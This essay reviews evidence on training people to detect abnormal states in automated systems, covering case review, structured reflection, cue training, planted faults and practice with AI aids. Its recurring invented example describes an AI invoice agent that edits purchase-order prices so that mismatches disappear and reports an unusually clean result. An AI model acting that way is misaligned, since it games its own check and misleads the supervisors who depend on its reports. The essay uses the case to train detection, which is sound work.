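The method is also slow. Klein, Borders and colleagues report in *Cognitive skills training* (2018) that planning, conducting and analysing the interviews can take several months, which few training departments can spare. One quicker approach is to ask an expert to invent a "scenario from hell" containing the difficulties that make the job hard. But an invented case can include only faults the expert can imagine, and any mistaken beliefs the expert has about the system will carry over into it.

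### A ShadowBox session

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the case-review format now called ShadowBox for his 2008 master's thesis. He wanted to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein later adapted the format to run without an expert instructor, and ShadowBox LLC now sells it.

Suppose a business wants to train people who supervise an AI agent that matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders. The steps in this invented example come from Klein and Borders, *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (2016).

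1. Before the training, several experienced supervisors work through the case. They rank the options at each decision point and explain their rankings. A trainer combines their answers and keeps a minority view where they disagree.
2. The trainee reads the opening. The agent has processed 400 invoices and reports that 2 do not match their purchase orders. On an ordinary day, about 20 do not match. The agent has permission to correct typing errors in the orders.
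3. The trainee ranks four things to look at next: the 2 mismatched invoices, a sample of the 398 that matched, the record of changes to purchase orders, and the time the agent took. The trainee also writes a short reason for the ranking.
4. The trainee sees the experts' answers. Most put the record of changes first, because 2 is a suspiciously low number and an agent that can edit the orders could have made them agree with the invoices. One expert would start with the sample, which might reveal a problem whatever its cause.
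5. The trainee writes down what the experts noticed that the trainee had missed, perhaps that an unusually good result can be a warning.
6. The case continues. The record shows that the agent changed the prices in 18 orders. The trainee now has to rank four goals: stopping the agent, preserving the evidence, undoing the changes and warning the finance team. The experts' answers follow as before.

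Klein and Borders think trainees learn mainly by comparing their reasons with the experts', and that the chance to match the experts' ranking keeps them interested. They compare this with a 1950 study by Bloom and Broder, in which weak students improved at multiple-choice tests after reading records of stronger students thinking aloud. The weak students had to work out for themselves how their own thinking differed.

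Trainees can work alone or in a group with a facilitator, according to ShadowBox's *User Manual*. One petrochemical plant shows each case to a group and collects their rankings with electronic clickers. The group then discusses how the trouble developed and how they might have prevented it. Klein and Borders believe that a similar exercise, the tactical decision game, trains people better than ShadowBox when a skilled facilitator runs it, though they have no data on this. They have also seen mediocre facilitators get disappointing results from the game.

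The format has a weakness as a way of teaching people to notice problems. Trainees know at every decision point that something needs attention, and the list of options may contain the clue. At work, with no such prompt, a supervisor might see only 2 mismatches, feel pleased and move on. Klein and Borders acknowledge that the preselected options are strong prompts. They also describe a video version in which trainees click whenever they see a relevant cue, then compare the time, place and reason for each click with the experts'. This is closer to real monitoring. If some videos showed nothing wrong, the clicks would also reveal false alarms.

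### What the ShadowBox trials measured

Hintze tested his method on 29 New York State fire officers who had been promoted to lieutenant within the past year. All worked through four cases in one day. Fourteen saw how a panel of 14 New York City officers, each with at least 15 years' experience, had ranked the options and why. The other 15 received no expert feedback. On the fourth case, the officers with feedback scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, compared with 73.6 for the others.

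The 95% confidence interval for this 13.3-point difference is about 6 to 21, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, Hintze did not account for how closely the officers agreed with the panel at the start. He also led a classroom discussion, so his own teaching may have contributed.

Klein and Borders then tested the method without a teacher on 59 US Marines (the reported group sizes add up to 60), using cases about dealing with civilians without antagonising them. Marines who received expert feedback chose the panel's top option at 46% of decision points in their first case and 59% in their fourth, a relative gain of 28%. The group without feedback finished at 44%. Each case had only three or four decision points, so the gain of 13 percentage points amounts to about half a decision per case.

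The two groups may not have been comparable. Klein and Borders write that they randomly assigned Marines to the groups at each of two bases, but everyone in the feedback group came from Camp Lejeune, while about half of the other group came from Camp Pendleton. They found no significant difference between the bases, though with groups of about 15 they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The changes reported for individual Marines imply that the comparison group's agreement with the panel fell by about nine percentage points between the first case and the last. These Marines may have got bored during three hours of ranking options without feedback. If so, the final gap between the groups came partly from feedback keeping people interested, not only from what it taught them.

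In a second evaluation, 30 newly commissioned Army officers worked through the same cases on tablets, taking 47 minutes on average. Their agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58%, a relative gain of 21%. There was no comparison group, and everyone took the cases in the same order, so practice or an easier final case could explain the rise. Klein and Borders reply that the first and last cases had produced similar scores among the Marines.

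More importantly, all these trials measured agreement with experts, not detection of real faults. For the cases about civilians, Klein and Borders began with a panel of eight experts and dropped five whose answers did not reflect the aim of gaining civilians' trust. That was defensible, since the five had little experience of working cooperatively with civilians, but it means trainees could score well by adopting the attitude the researchers wanted to teach. Similarly, a supervisor could learn to choose "check the record of changes" in every exercise and still overlook an agent's edits at work.

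By 2018 the developers had become more cautious. Klein and colleagues wrote that experts' rankings should not count as ground truth, and that discoveries in one case do not necessarily carry over to the next. Cases they had designed around a particular change of attitude tended to have questions with "right" answers, which trainees learned to game. They wanted to measure performance at work, but their clients rarely had clear, objective measures of it.

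The developers deserve credit for these admissions, but independent testing is still needed. Klein and Borders both work for ShadowBox LLC, so they have a commercial interest in the results of their own evaluations.

### Trials with plant operators

Control Design's *New training strategy improves operator performance more than 25%* (2015), a short trade-press report, describes the most relevant test for operators of automated systems, which used a simulator of an ethylene plant. After ShadowBox training, operators finished the scenarios faster and were 26% better at identifying the root cause of the problem. The researchers counterbalanced the design, so differences in scenario difficulty should not explain the gain.

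Finding the root cause is a better measure than agreeing with a panel, because a simulated fault has a known cause, but it still tests diagnosis rather than unprompted noticing. The report omits the number of operators and how often they suspected faults that weren't there. Borders and Klein also ran this test themselves. They then planned to train operators with a case from one unit and test them on a similar unit, which would have been a useful test of transfer.

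Chemical Processing's *DOD ShadowBox Technique Improves Console Operator Skills* (2014) describes a pilot that preceded this work, in which new console operators looked at a series of screenshots from a plant event and answered questions about it. ShadowBox LLC has since written more than 20 cases for the refining and petrochemical industry, on subjects such as distillation and fouling. Its *Case Studies* page describes continued use by leading companies but gives no performance figures.

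Hospitals have also adopted the idea. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions for doctors in Scotland in which small groups watch videos of experienced doctors at work and stop to discuss what to do. Many of the doctors found this less stressful than acting out an emergency. The instructors noticed that groups felt able to criticise the doctor on the screen, which can be awkward when a colleague has just performed in front of them. These are good reasons to run such sessions, but the evaluation consists of participants' comments and instructors' observations, and it did not test whether the doctors became better at recognising a patient in trouble.

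### Reflection on medical cases

Medical education has produced better evidence on learning, partly because a written case can have a correct diagnosis. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes one procedure. A doctor reads a case and makes an initial diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present but are not. The doctor then does the same for alternative diagnoses. Listing absent findings makes people look for the kind of cue the cruiser commander used when he noticed that no other ship was reporting the missile.

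In *Reflection as a strategy to foster medical students' acquisition of diagnostic competence* (2012), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues tested whether structured reflection on practice cases helps students diagnose later ones. They divided 46 fourth-year students into three groups, which either reflected on the practice cases in a structured way, gave an immediate diagnosis, or listed possible diagnoses. All three groups took one test straight afterwards and another a week later. The reflection group's scores rose between the tests while the other groups' fell, leaving the reflection group ahead on the second test. Testing people only on the day of training, as the ShadowBox trials did, could therefore give a misleading estimate of a method's value.

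Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *How can students' diagnostic competence benefit most from practice with clinical cases?*, tested transfer in a larger experiment, using the same three kinds of practice with 110 students. A week later, the students diagnosed new cases of the diseases they had practised and cases of related diseases they had not practised. The reflection group did better than the others on both.

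The result for related diseases is the best evidence here that case review teaches people more than how to recognise the cases they studied. One explanation, from *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning*, is that reflection helps students build illness scripts, or organised knowledge of how diseases usually present. Students who work out why a patient does not have a disease also learn about that disease, which would explain why the benefit extended to plausible alternatives. The same explanation gives less reason to expect a benefit with a fault that nobody considered during practice.

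Studying someone else's reasoning may be more efficient than reflecting alone. *Effects of free, cued and modelled reflection on medical students' diagnostic competence* (Ibiapina, Mamede and colleagues, 2014) compared students who reflected without guidance with others who followed cues or studied examples of correct reflection. Cues and examples both led to more learning than unguided reflection, and the students who studied examples seemed to learn more with less effort. This supports ShadowBox's use of experts' reasons, though ShadowBox trainees make their own judgement first.

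Other studies have tested whether reflecting on a case improves the diagnosis of that same case, with mixed results. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), 186 students diagnosed cases from first impressions or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Reflection did not make them more accurate. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which conscious deliberation helped junior doctors with complex cases but made students less accurate. According to the review, the doctors may have benefited only from having more time.

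These findings are compatible with Mamede's, because reflecting on a case can help a person with later cases even if it doesn't improve their answer to the current one. Reflection can also improve the current answer without helping with later cases, as may have happened with the NASA scientists' error inventory.

Participants in all these experiments were asked for a diagnosis, so the experiments did not test whether people notice a problem unprompted either. The students were also much less experienced than most operators, and a week is a short delay compared with the years an operator may go without meeting a serious fault.

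### Mistakes and debriefs

In 2006 Joung, Hesketh and Neal compared two kinds of case in training for firefighters. One group studied incidents in which the officers in charge made errors with serious consequences, while another studied the same incidents handled without errors. The researchers then tested how well the firefighters could adapt their thinking, and found some support for the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes. Because the study compared one kind of case with another, it can't show how much either kind improves on no review.

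Errors might teach more than successes because an account of a failure can show where a reader's mistaken belief leads, whereas an account of a successful operation can leave that belief intact. *The Misdiagnosis Tracker*, a study of an exercise for medical students, similarly argues that most courses reinforce correct diagnoses and neglect wrong ones.

In a debriefing, also called an after-action review, people usually review their own recent performance. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations compared with control conditions. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79. These are large effects for a fairly cheap kind of training. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe theirs as an improvement of about 25%, which means that an average person would move from the 50th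 to about the 75th percentile of the comparison group, not that people would find 25% more faults.

An operator who has watched a steady plant for eight hours also has very little to discuss in a debrief, unlike a team that has just finished a difficult exercise. The operator may not even know about a fault they missed. Debriefing these operators probably works best after a simulated fault.

The table compares the main lines of evidence.

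| Training | Compared with | Outcome | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feedback for fire officers (Hintze) | Same cases without feedback | Agreement with experts | Same day | 86.9 against 73.6 |
| Expert feedback for Marines (Klein and Borders) | Same cases without feedback | Agreement with experts | Same day | 59% against 44% |
| ShadowBox for plant operators (Control Design) | Counterbalanced test without prior ShadowBox training | Finding the root cause | Not reported | 26% better |
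| Structured reflection for medical students, 2014 (Mamede and colleagues) | Giving one diagnosis, or listing several | Correct diagnosis of new cases | One week | Better on practised and related diseases |
| Cases containing errors (Joung and colleagues) | Same incidents without errors | Adaptive thinking | After training | Some advantage |
| Debriefs (two meta-analyses) | Mostly no debrief | Mainly task performance | Varied | 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations |

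Feedback and reflection clearly change what people do on later cases, and the medical experiments suggest that some of the benefit carries over to cases they have not practised. But none of the outcomes in the table measures how often people raise false alarms.

### Hindsight and unusual cases

Once people know how a case ended, they tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some readers the outcome. Those readers rated the outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know it. A trainee who reads that the Royal Majesty ran aground may find it hard to believe that an officer ignored high red lights, but the officer did not know then which details would end up in an accident report.

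Making trainees judge first gives some protection against hindsight bias, because their written answers record what they thought before they knew the outcome. The experts should also answer before they know it. Otherwise their answers may benefit from hindsight, and trainees may conclude that experts see far more than they really do. Case writers also know the outcome, so they can easily leave out details that turned out not to matter.

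The choice of cases can also mislead people about how common trouble is. Cases from the critical decision method include few ordinary days, so someone who trains only on them may come to expect every odd reading to lead to disaster. Companies may also lack a fair sample of incidents to choose from. Chemical Processing's *ShadowBox KO's Chemical Operator Skills Gaps* reports that firms with zero tolerance for mistakes hear fewer accounts of them. Klein and colleagues similarly found that trainees stopped exploring freely if their employer also used the exercises to evaluate them.

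A partial remedy is to pair each abnormal case with a normal one that starts the same way. In a second version of the invoice case, the agent might again report only 2 mismatches, but this time because a large supplier has started sending invoices electronically. The record of changes would contain nothing unusual. The trainee would have to learn what separates the two cases, because always suspecting a problem would be right only half the time. The false alarm about the scaffold and the boiler would be worth reviewing for the same reason.

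### A trial that would answer the question

Researchers could test case review by randomly assigning people who supervise the same kind of automated system to three groups. One group would do structured review, another would spend the same time on the same cases without expert feedback, and the third would see no cases and get only a warning that faults are more common than people expect. If the warning improved recognition as much as the review did, the review would probably be making people more suspicious rather than better at telling abnormal states from normal ones.

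The training should be spread over several weeks. Klein and colleagues recommend one case per session, or two at most, because working through a case is tiring. Their own evaluations usually covered four or more cases in one session, so a trial with shorter sessions would test the method more fairly.

Everyone would then monitor recorded shifts or a long run of AI outputs in which the researchers had hidden faults new to all the participants. Nobody would ask the participants whether a particular case looked normal. Some faults should work in the same way as those in the training but look different, and others should be of kinds the training never covered. The normal material should include harmless oddities. The researchers would count hits and false alarms soon after the training, and again several months later with new faults. People who sell the training should not score the results.

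Suppose supervisors in the comparison group catch 45% of hidden faults, and review would raise this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group would need about 173 independent judgements of abnormal cases. Several judgements by one person are not independent, because someone who catches one fault is more likely to catch another. The usual correction is to multiply 173 by

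1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of abnormal cases each person judges, and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. If each person judges ten and ρ is 0.1, a group needs about 329 judgements, or 33 people. If ρ is 0.2, it needs about 485 judgements, or 49 people. The researchers should recruit more than that, since some people will leave before the second test. They should also draw each person's ten faults from a larger set, or the result might hold only for those ten faults.

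If 2% of the cases were abnormal, each person would have to examine 500 cases to see ten faults. That is a lot of work, but the other 490 cases could be used to measure false alarms. Suppose the comparison group wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases. If the review group caught 60% of faults but wrongly flagged about 10% of normal cases, both groups would have the same d' (sensitivity), about 1.5, and review would only have made people more willing to flag cases. If the review group's false-alarm rate was also 5%, its d' would be about 1.9, which would be evidence that review had helped people recognise abnormal cases.

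## What other practice prepares operators for abnormal states?

Case review is slow, so trainees work through only a few cases, and they know that each one contains something to find. Pilots, radiologists and airport security staff also train in quicker or less predictable ways. Some of this training teaches people what a particular fault looks like, which helps only if the fault appears in roughly that form. Other training is meant to help with faults they haven't been told about.

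### Learning the signs of worsening weather

Pilots who fly by sight sometimes fly on into cloud or mist until they can no longer see where they are going. Kim (2011), in *The Effects of Weather Recognition Training on General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment*, cites US figures in which weather contributed to only 6% of general aviation accidents, but 70% of those weather-related accidents were fatal. The weather often gets worse gradually, so there is no obvious moment to turn back. Experience may not teach pilots to recognise the signs well. Kim describes a 2008 study by Coyne and colleagues in which pilots qualified to fly on instruments judged cloud height and visibility no better than pilots without that qualification.

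WeatherWise, a free computer program, teaches these signs in about 20 minutes. Pilots first judge whether the weather in various pictures is good enough for visual flight. They then see their total score, but not which answers were wrong, to show them that they can't judge this reliably. Next the program explains seven cues, including the height, colour and density of the cloud, rain showers, and the clearance above the ground. Pilots look for these cues in pictures and get feedback. Later exercises cover an accident and a flight shown in short video clips, in which the pilot has to choose when to divert to another airport.

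In *Weatherwise*, Wiggins and O'Hare (2003) tested the program, which they had helped to develop, with 66 pilots. Pilots who had used it were more likely to use the cues, and there was some evidence that they made more timely decisions.

Kim tested whether what pilots learned from pictures in WeatherWise carried over to a flight simulator. Twenty pilots used WeatherWise and another 20 watched a video about fatigue. All 40 then set out on a simulated flight of 132 nautical miles, in which visibility fell and the clouds got lower. The WeatherWise group flew an average of 26.6 nautical miles into bad weather before diverting, compared with 41.3 for the others. The difference of 14.7 nautical miles (95% confidence interval about 6 to 23) is about eight minutes of flying at 110 knots.

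The trained pilots also judged the height of the cloud more accurately, which fits the idea that they had learned to read a cue. They were no better at judging visibility, and the two groups reported similar attitudes to risk. However, the weather got worse on every flight, so a pilot who turned back at the first grey cloud would have done well on Kim's measure. No flight had harmless cloud to test whether pilots would turn back unnecessarily. The pilots flew soon after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

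Even perfect recognition would not prevent all these accidents. Goh and Wiegmann's 2002 analysis of accident records, which Kim also describes, found that in about 76% of accidents where pilots flying by sight entered cloud or poor visibility, the pilot had intentionally flown into bad weather. Investigators can easily misjudge a pilot's intentions after a crash, but the figure suggests that many pilots saw the weather and carried on. Recognising the signs earlier could still help them, because people find it harder to turn back once they have flown most of the way.

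Skill with cues may even encourage some pilots to continue into bad weather. In a separate simulator study, Wiggins chose 20 pilots, some who had made more use of cues in an earlier task and some who had made less, and had them fly into gradually worsening weather. Those who had made more use of cues were more likely to continue as planned, while the others were more likely to descend or divert. The skilled pilots may have judged correctly that they could go on for longer, or been overconfident. Either way, a good score on a cue test doesn't guarantee that a pilot will turn back sooner.

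### Practising on many classified examples

Trainees can also learn by judging many cases quickly and finding out after each one whether they were right. This gives them the practice and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. The trainer can also choose what share of the cases is abnormal. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016) notes that teaching collections of X-rays usually contain mostly abnormal ones, whereas most images in ordinary hospital work are normal.

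van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, tested what this mix does to 103 medical students with no formal training in reading chest X-rays. Each student practised on 20 images and learned after each one whether it was normal and, if not, what the disease was. For some students 30% of the practice images were normal, and for others 70%. The students also watched a 23-minute lecture, either before or after practising. They then took a test of 20 new images, of which 12 were normal. The table shows the results, with d' (sensitivity) and c (criterion) calculated from the group averages.

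| Normal images in practice | Lecture | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | After practice | 97.5% | 47.5% | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| 70% | After practice | 89.1% | 34.8% | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 30% | Before practice | 96.7% | 41.7% | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| 70% | Before practice | 89.6% | 27.2% | 1.9 | −0.3 |

Students who had practised on mostly abnormal images caught more of the abnormal test images but also flagged more of the normal ones, so most of the difference was in how readily they flagged an image. The proportion of abnormal images in practice made no clear difference to how often students named the right disease, and every group did so about half the time. The d' values are rough because the test had only eight abnormal images, and many students must have caught all of them. Van Geel and colleagues report that Martin Pusic and colleagues found the same trade-off in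 2012 among emergency-medicine residents, who already had some experience of reading X-rays.

The order of teaching had a more useful effect. Students who watched the lecture first raised fewer false alarms and caught as many abnormal images. They seem to have become slightly better at telling normal images from abnormal ones, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the mix.

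When faults are rare, a looser criterion can add many false alarms for each extra fault caught. Suppose the students who had the lecture first were to read 1,000 X-rays, 10 of them abnormal. At the rates in the table, those who had practised on mostly abnormal images would catch 9.7 of the 10 on average, compared with 9.0 for the others. They would also raise about 413 false alarms instead of 269, or roughly 200 more for each extra abnormal image they caught. That might be acceptable if a second look takes seconds and a miss could kill someone, but not if each flag stops a production line.

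A trainer might therefore want to copy the mix that people will meet at work, but practice with very few abnormal cases takes a long time to teach anyone what they look like. Practice with plenty of them might also partly offset the reluctance to flag that people develop when abnormal cases are rare. Van Geel's study doesn't show how long this shift would last, because nobody in it went on to read hundreds of mostly normal images.

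Accuracy itself improves with enough practice. *Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation Among Orthopaedic Surgery Postgraduate Trainees* reports on 115 trainee surgeons who looked for fractures and dislocations in children's X-rays and received immediate feedback. They made 64,489 judgements, about 560 each, and their accuracy rose by 10.5% between their first 25 cases and their last 25. Part of this gain may be luck, because trainees practised until they reached a 90% standard, which is more likely to happen during a lucky run. The study also had no comparison group that learned in another way.

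The mix of normal and abnormal cases affects test results as well as practice. Hardy, Flintham and Snaith (2016), in *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, found that radiographers caught 87.1% of abnormal images in a test assembled with many abnormal cases, but 78.5% in one that matched their ordinary workload. A hospital that relied on the first test would probably underestimate how many abnormal images its staff miss.

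This kind of practice suits faults for which trainers can collect many examples. The test in van Geel's study used new images, so the students had to do more than remember pictures, but the lecture had covered every disease in the test. The results don't show how the students would have responded to a disease the lecture hadn't covered.

### Planting faults in live work

After practice sessions, operators return to work where faults are rare and they may never learn that they missed one. Airport security provides feedback on the job through threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags the threat, the software reveals that it was artificial, and if they miss it, the software notifies them immediately.

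Planted threats make targets more common and keep screeners expecting to find something. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage in which targets were rare. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made them more willing to report rare ones in later searches. This is a shift in criterion, meaning how readily people report a target, so screeners who see many planted threats may also search more harmless bags.

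The method produces records that an employer can use to measure a screener's performance. Suppose a screener sees 1,000 bags in a shift and the software adds a threat to one in 100. Over 20 shifts, the screener will see 200 planted threats. If the screener catches 160 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 74% to 85%, which is precise enough to show whether further training makes a noticeable difference. Searching the flagged bags also shows how many were false alarms.

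A planted fault is useful only if it resembles a real one. A screener who sees the same library of threat images for years may learn to recognise those images, or some flaw in how the software blends them into the X-ray of a bag. The screener's hit rate would then rise without the screener getting better at finding real bombs. An employer can check for this by occasionally planting threats from a new set of images, or by sending a real bag with a dummy weapon through the machine.

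Companies could do something similar with AI agents. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the research vendor planted one dangerous command to measure how many people would refuse it. To turn this into training, companies would have to tell people immediately when they had approved a planted command, explain what it would have done, and make sure it could never run. Users would need to know that such tests happen, or they might reasonably stop trusting the tool.

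### Being surprised

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies, such as an engine failure on take-off, in a simulator. Many know in advance which emergencies they will face and when, so they practise the response but, like ShadowBox trainees, hardly ever have to notice the problem unprompted.

In 2013 Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether airline pilots respond as well to abnormal events when these are less predictable than in training. They gave 18 pilots three events from their regular training, both in the usual way and at less predictable moments. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. The same pilots faced both versions, so a difference in ability between groups can't explain the result. The pilots had evidently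 learned what to do, but this knowledge was partly tied to the setting where they had practised.

In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues compared predictable and unpredictable training for 20 pilots in a simulator. All of them practised handling control problems, but half had more varied practice and did not know what was coming. That group did better in a later scenario designed to surprise them. With only ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Because their training was both more varied and less predictable, the study can't show which difference helped more.

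Unpredictable training makes pilots practise noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what kind of problem it is, which automation usually leaves to them. It may also help them recover faster from the initial shock. It's less clear that it helps with slow or quiet faults. A pilot will feel an aircraft roll unexpectedly, but the officers of the Royal Majesty felt nothing when their GPS receiver lost the satellite signal. Simulator training for that kind of fault would need long stretches of normal running and some sessions with no fault at all. Simulator time is expensive, and few employers are likely to pay for hours in which nothing goes wrong.

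### Knowing how the plant works

A procedure lists what an operator should do when certain signs appear, so it works only for faults that somebody has foreseen. An operator who understands how the plant works can sometimes reason about other faults. Suppose a tank leaks and its controller keeps the level steady by letting in more water. A rule to act when the level falls will not help, but an operator who knows what the controller does can see that the valve has opened further than usual and ask where the water is going.

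In 2007, Robert Hockey, Jürgen Sauer and David Wastell used a simulated process-control task to compare teaching people how a system works with teaching them rules for handling it. The study supports teaching how the system works if operators will face faults they haven't practised. But operators also need to act fast when a familiar fault appears, and following a well-practised rule is quicker than working out the answer from first principles.

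Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites a classic finding that people seldom notice without prompting that a new case calls for a rule they already know. An officer might explain in a classroom that two instruments sharing one source will agree even when both are wrong, yet never think of this on the bridge at night. Teaching the principle through several different examples, then testing it on an unannounced one, would give the officer practice at noticing when it applies.

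People can sometimes retain principles and apply them well to new cases, though. Trattner also points to trials in which school lessons or a podcast taught people rules for judging claims about medical treatments. The lessons still helped a year later, and a rule about evidence can apply to treatments not covered in class. But people in such tests know they have a claim to judge.

### Meeting an aid's mistakes

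Operators who use an automated aid must also learn that it can be wrong. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees saw the aid make errors during training, while others were only warned that it could fail. Those who had seen errors later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses.

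Even after this training, people did not check everything they should have. Those who checked less tended to be the ones who followed a false diagnosis from the aid, so the training reduced the risk of being misled but did not remove it. A person who checks the right readings may still fail to notice that they contradict the aid's diagnosis.

The effect of meeting a mistake may also fade. Trattner proposes a formula for how reliable a person thinks an aid is after seeing it give n answers, of which m were right:

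perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability the person was told to expect, and κ is the number of observed answers to which they give the same weight as that information. Suppose an instructor says that an aid is right 80% of the time and the trainee gives this the same weight as ten observed answers. After 30 correct answers in a row, the trainee's estimate will rise from 80% to 95%, and after 90 it will be 98%. If people check less as they trust an aid more, a warning on the first day will have little effect by the end of the month. Planting an occasional wrong answer would keep the estimate lower, provided the operator learns that the answer was wrong.

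Trattner also argues that doubt helps people learn only because it makes them check. For example, a user might be judging the claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only trial tested trained athletes. If an assistant correctly says that the evidence is insufficient, a trusting user can copy the answer and learn little. If the user instead had to choose which change to the trial would alter the verdict, they would have to work out that the trial tested the wrong people, however reliable they thought the assistant was.

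If this theory is right, requiring a check should teach people as much as making them doubt the assistant, and doubt should add nothing once the check is compulsory. This matters because planting errors in an aid's advice carries risks that a compulsory check does not. But Trattner has so far only simulated the model, and the theory assumes that people get a correct explanation from another source after every answer, which operators rarely do at work.

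### Practice with AI systems

Most experiments with AI advice give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. A typical study had one session of about 30 judgements, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten included conditions with such feedback.

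Berger and colleagues compared the performance of a person and an AI system working together with that of whichever did better alone. When people saw the AI's explanations but received no feedback, the combination scored 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 better, though the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. A plausible reason is that an explanation can be persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong, and feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to come with errors.

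The review compares different studies, and none of the 74 varied feedback within a single experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may also have had easier tasks or different systems. A better joint score also doesn't show that people became better at spotting errors, because they can raise it by learning to defer to an AI that is usually right. Still, the review is a good reason not to conclude from experiments without feedback that training can't work.

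Seeing an AI's answers does not replace feedback on whether they are right. In *Learning from the machine*, eight radiology residents each read 150 chest X-rays and were then split into two matched groups. One group read 200 more with a computer aid as a second reader, while the other read the same images without it. According to the study's title, AI assistance "is not an effective learning tool" for this purpose. With only eight residents, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Trattner describes a larger set of experiments in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they saw its recommendation with the explanation, they learned no more than from being told whether their own answers were right.

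Practising with an AI's predictions can also help people match their confidence to their accuracy. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 beginners estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 judgements with feedback, practised while seeing an AI's predictions, and then made 120 judgements unaided. The AI was about 94% accurate in every group. One group saw its original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, which were often close to 0% or 100%. The rest saw only its yes-or-no answers.

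At first, all three groups were far too certain. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, about 70% of the cells that people rated 95% likely to be blasts actually were blasts. After practice, about 83% were. Both figures are averages from the researchers' model. Overconfidence fell little or not at all in the other two groups. All three groups became slightly more accurate at sorting the cells, by about 3 or 4 percentage points, with no clear difference between them.

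The cautious AI therefore seems to have taught people mainly to be less certain, without making them better than the other groups at telling blasts from normal cells. That still helps a supervisor decide when to ask for a second opinion. But it worked because these beginners were overconfident, and it would not help someone who already doubts too much. The result also does not justify showing operators inaccurate probabilities during real work, when they need to know how far to trust the system.

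People can quickly learn to spot AI-made content when it has visible flaws. In 2025 Katie Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes teaching people to look for errors in AI-made faces, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Without training, ordinary participants recognised 31% of the fake faces, and people with exceptional face-recognition skills recognised 41%. Trained participants in the two groups recognised 51% and 64%. The training taught specific cues, so it should stop working when newer image generators no longer make those mistakes. Like familiarity with ChatGPT's style, it also does little to help a supervisor find wrong answers.

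General lessons about AI may do little to protect people from its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, along with a language model's advice, to 44 physicians who had completed about 20 hours of training in AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the group whose advice contained no errors.

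The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop, but it clearly did not protect these physicians completely. A physician who knows that language models make mistakes still has to work out which of six answers is wrong, either by recognising a sign of error in the answer or by checking it against the case. The physicians might have done better after practising on answers with marked errors, as the trainee surgeons practised on X-rays, but the trial did not test this.

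### Choosing practice for known and new faults

Cue training and large sets of classified examples are the best choices for faults that have happened before and have visible signs. They are cheap, and the evidence for them includes tests on images or simulated flights that were new to the trainees. Planted faults suit people who have already learned the signs but rarely see them at work. All these methods also need a regular supply of normal cases, including odd but harmless ones.

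None of these methods can supply examples of a fault that has never occurred. To prepare operators for new faults, it makes more sense to teach them how the system works and to vary the training so that they have to recognise problems without a prompt. The studies behind this advice are small, and the faults in them were new only to the participants. The test designers knew what the faults were and that they could be found, but a new fault in a real plant may be unknown to everyone and may not be detectable.

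Practice with one kind of error in an automated aid teaches people to recognise that error. It can also make them check the aid more often, which can reveal errors nobody expected. The habit of checking is therefore useful even when a new version of an AI system stops making the old mistakes, but only if the operator has an independent source to check against.

An employer could combine these kinds of practice for people who supervise an invoice-matching agent. New supervisors might judge a few hundred past invoices with immediate feedback, then learn which records the agent can change. The employer could then plant an occasional false match in their daily work. Every few months, it could add a kind of fault that wasn't used in training and compare how many supervisors caught it with how many caught the familiar ones. If supervisors caught nearly all the familiar faults but hardly any of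 the new ones, more examples of the familiar faults would be unlikely to help.
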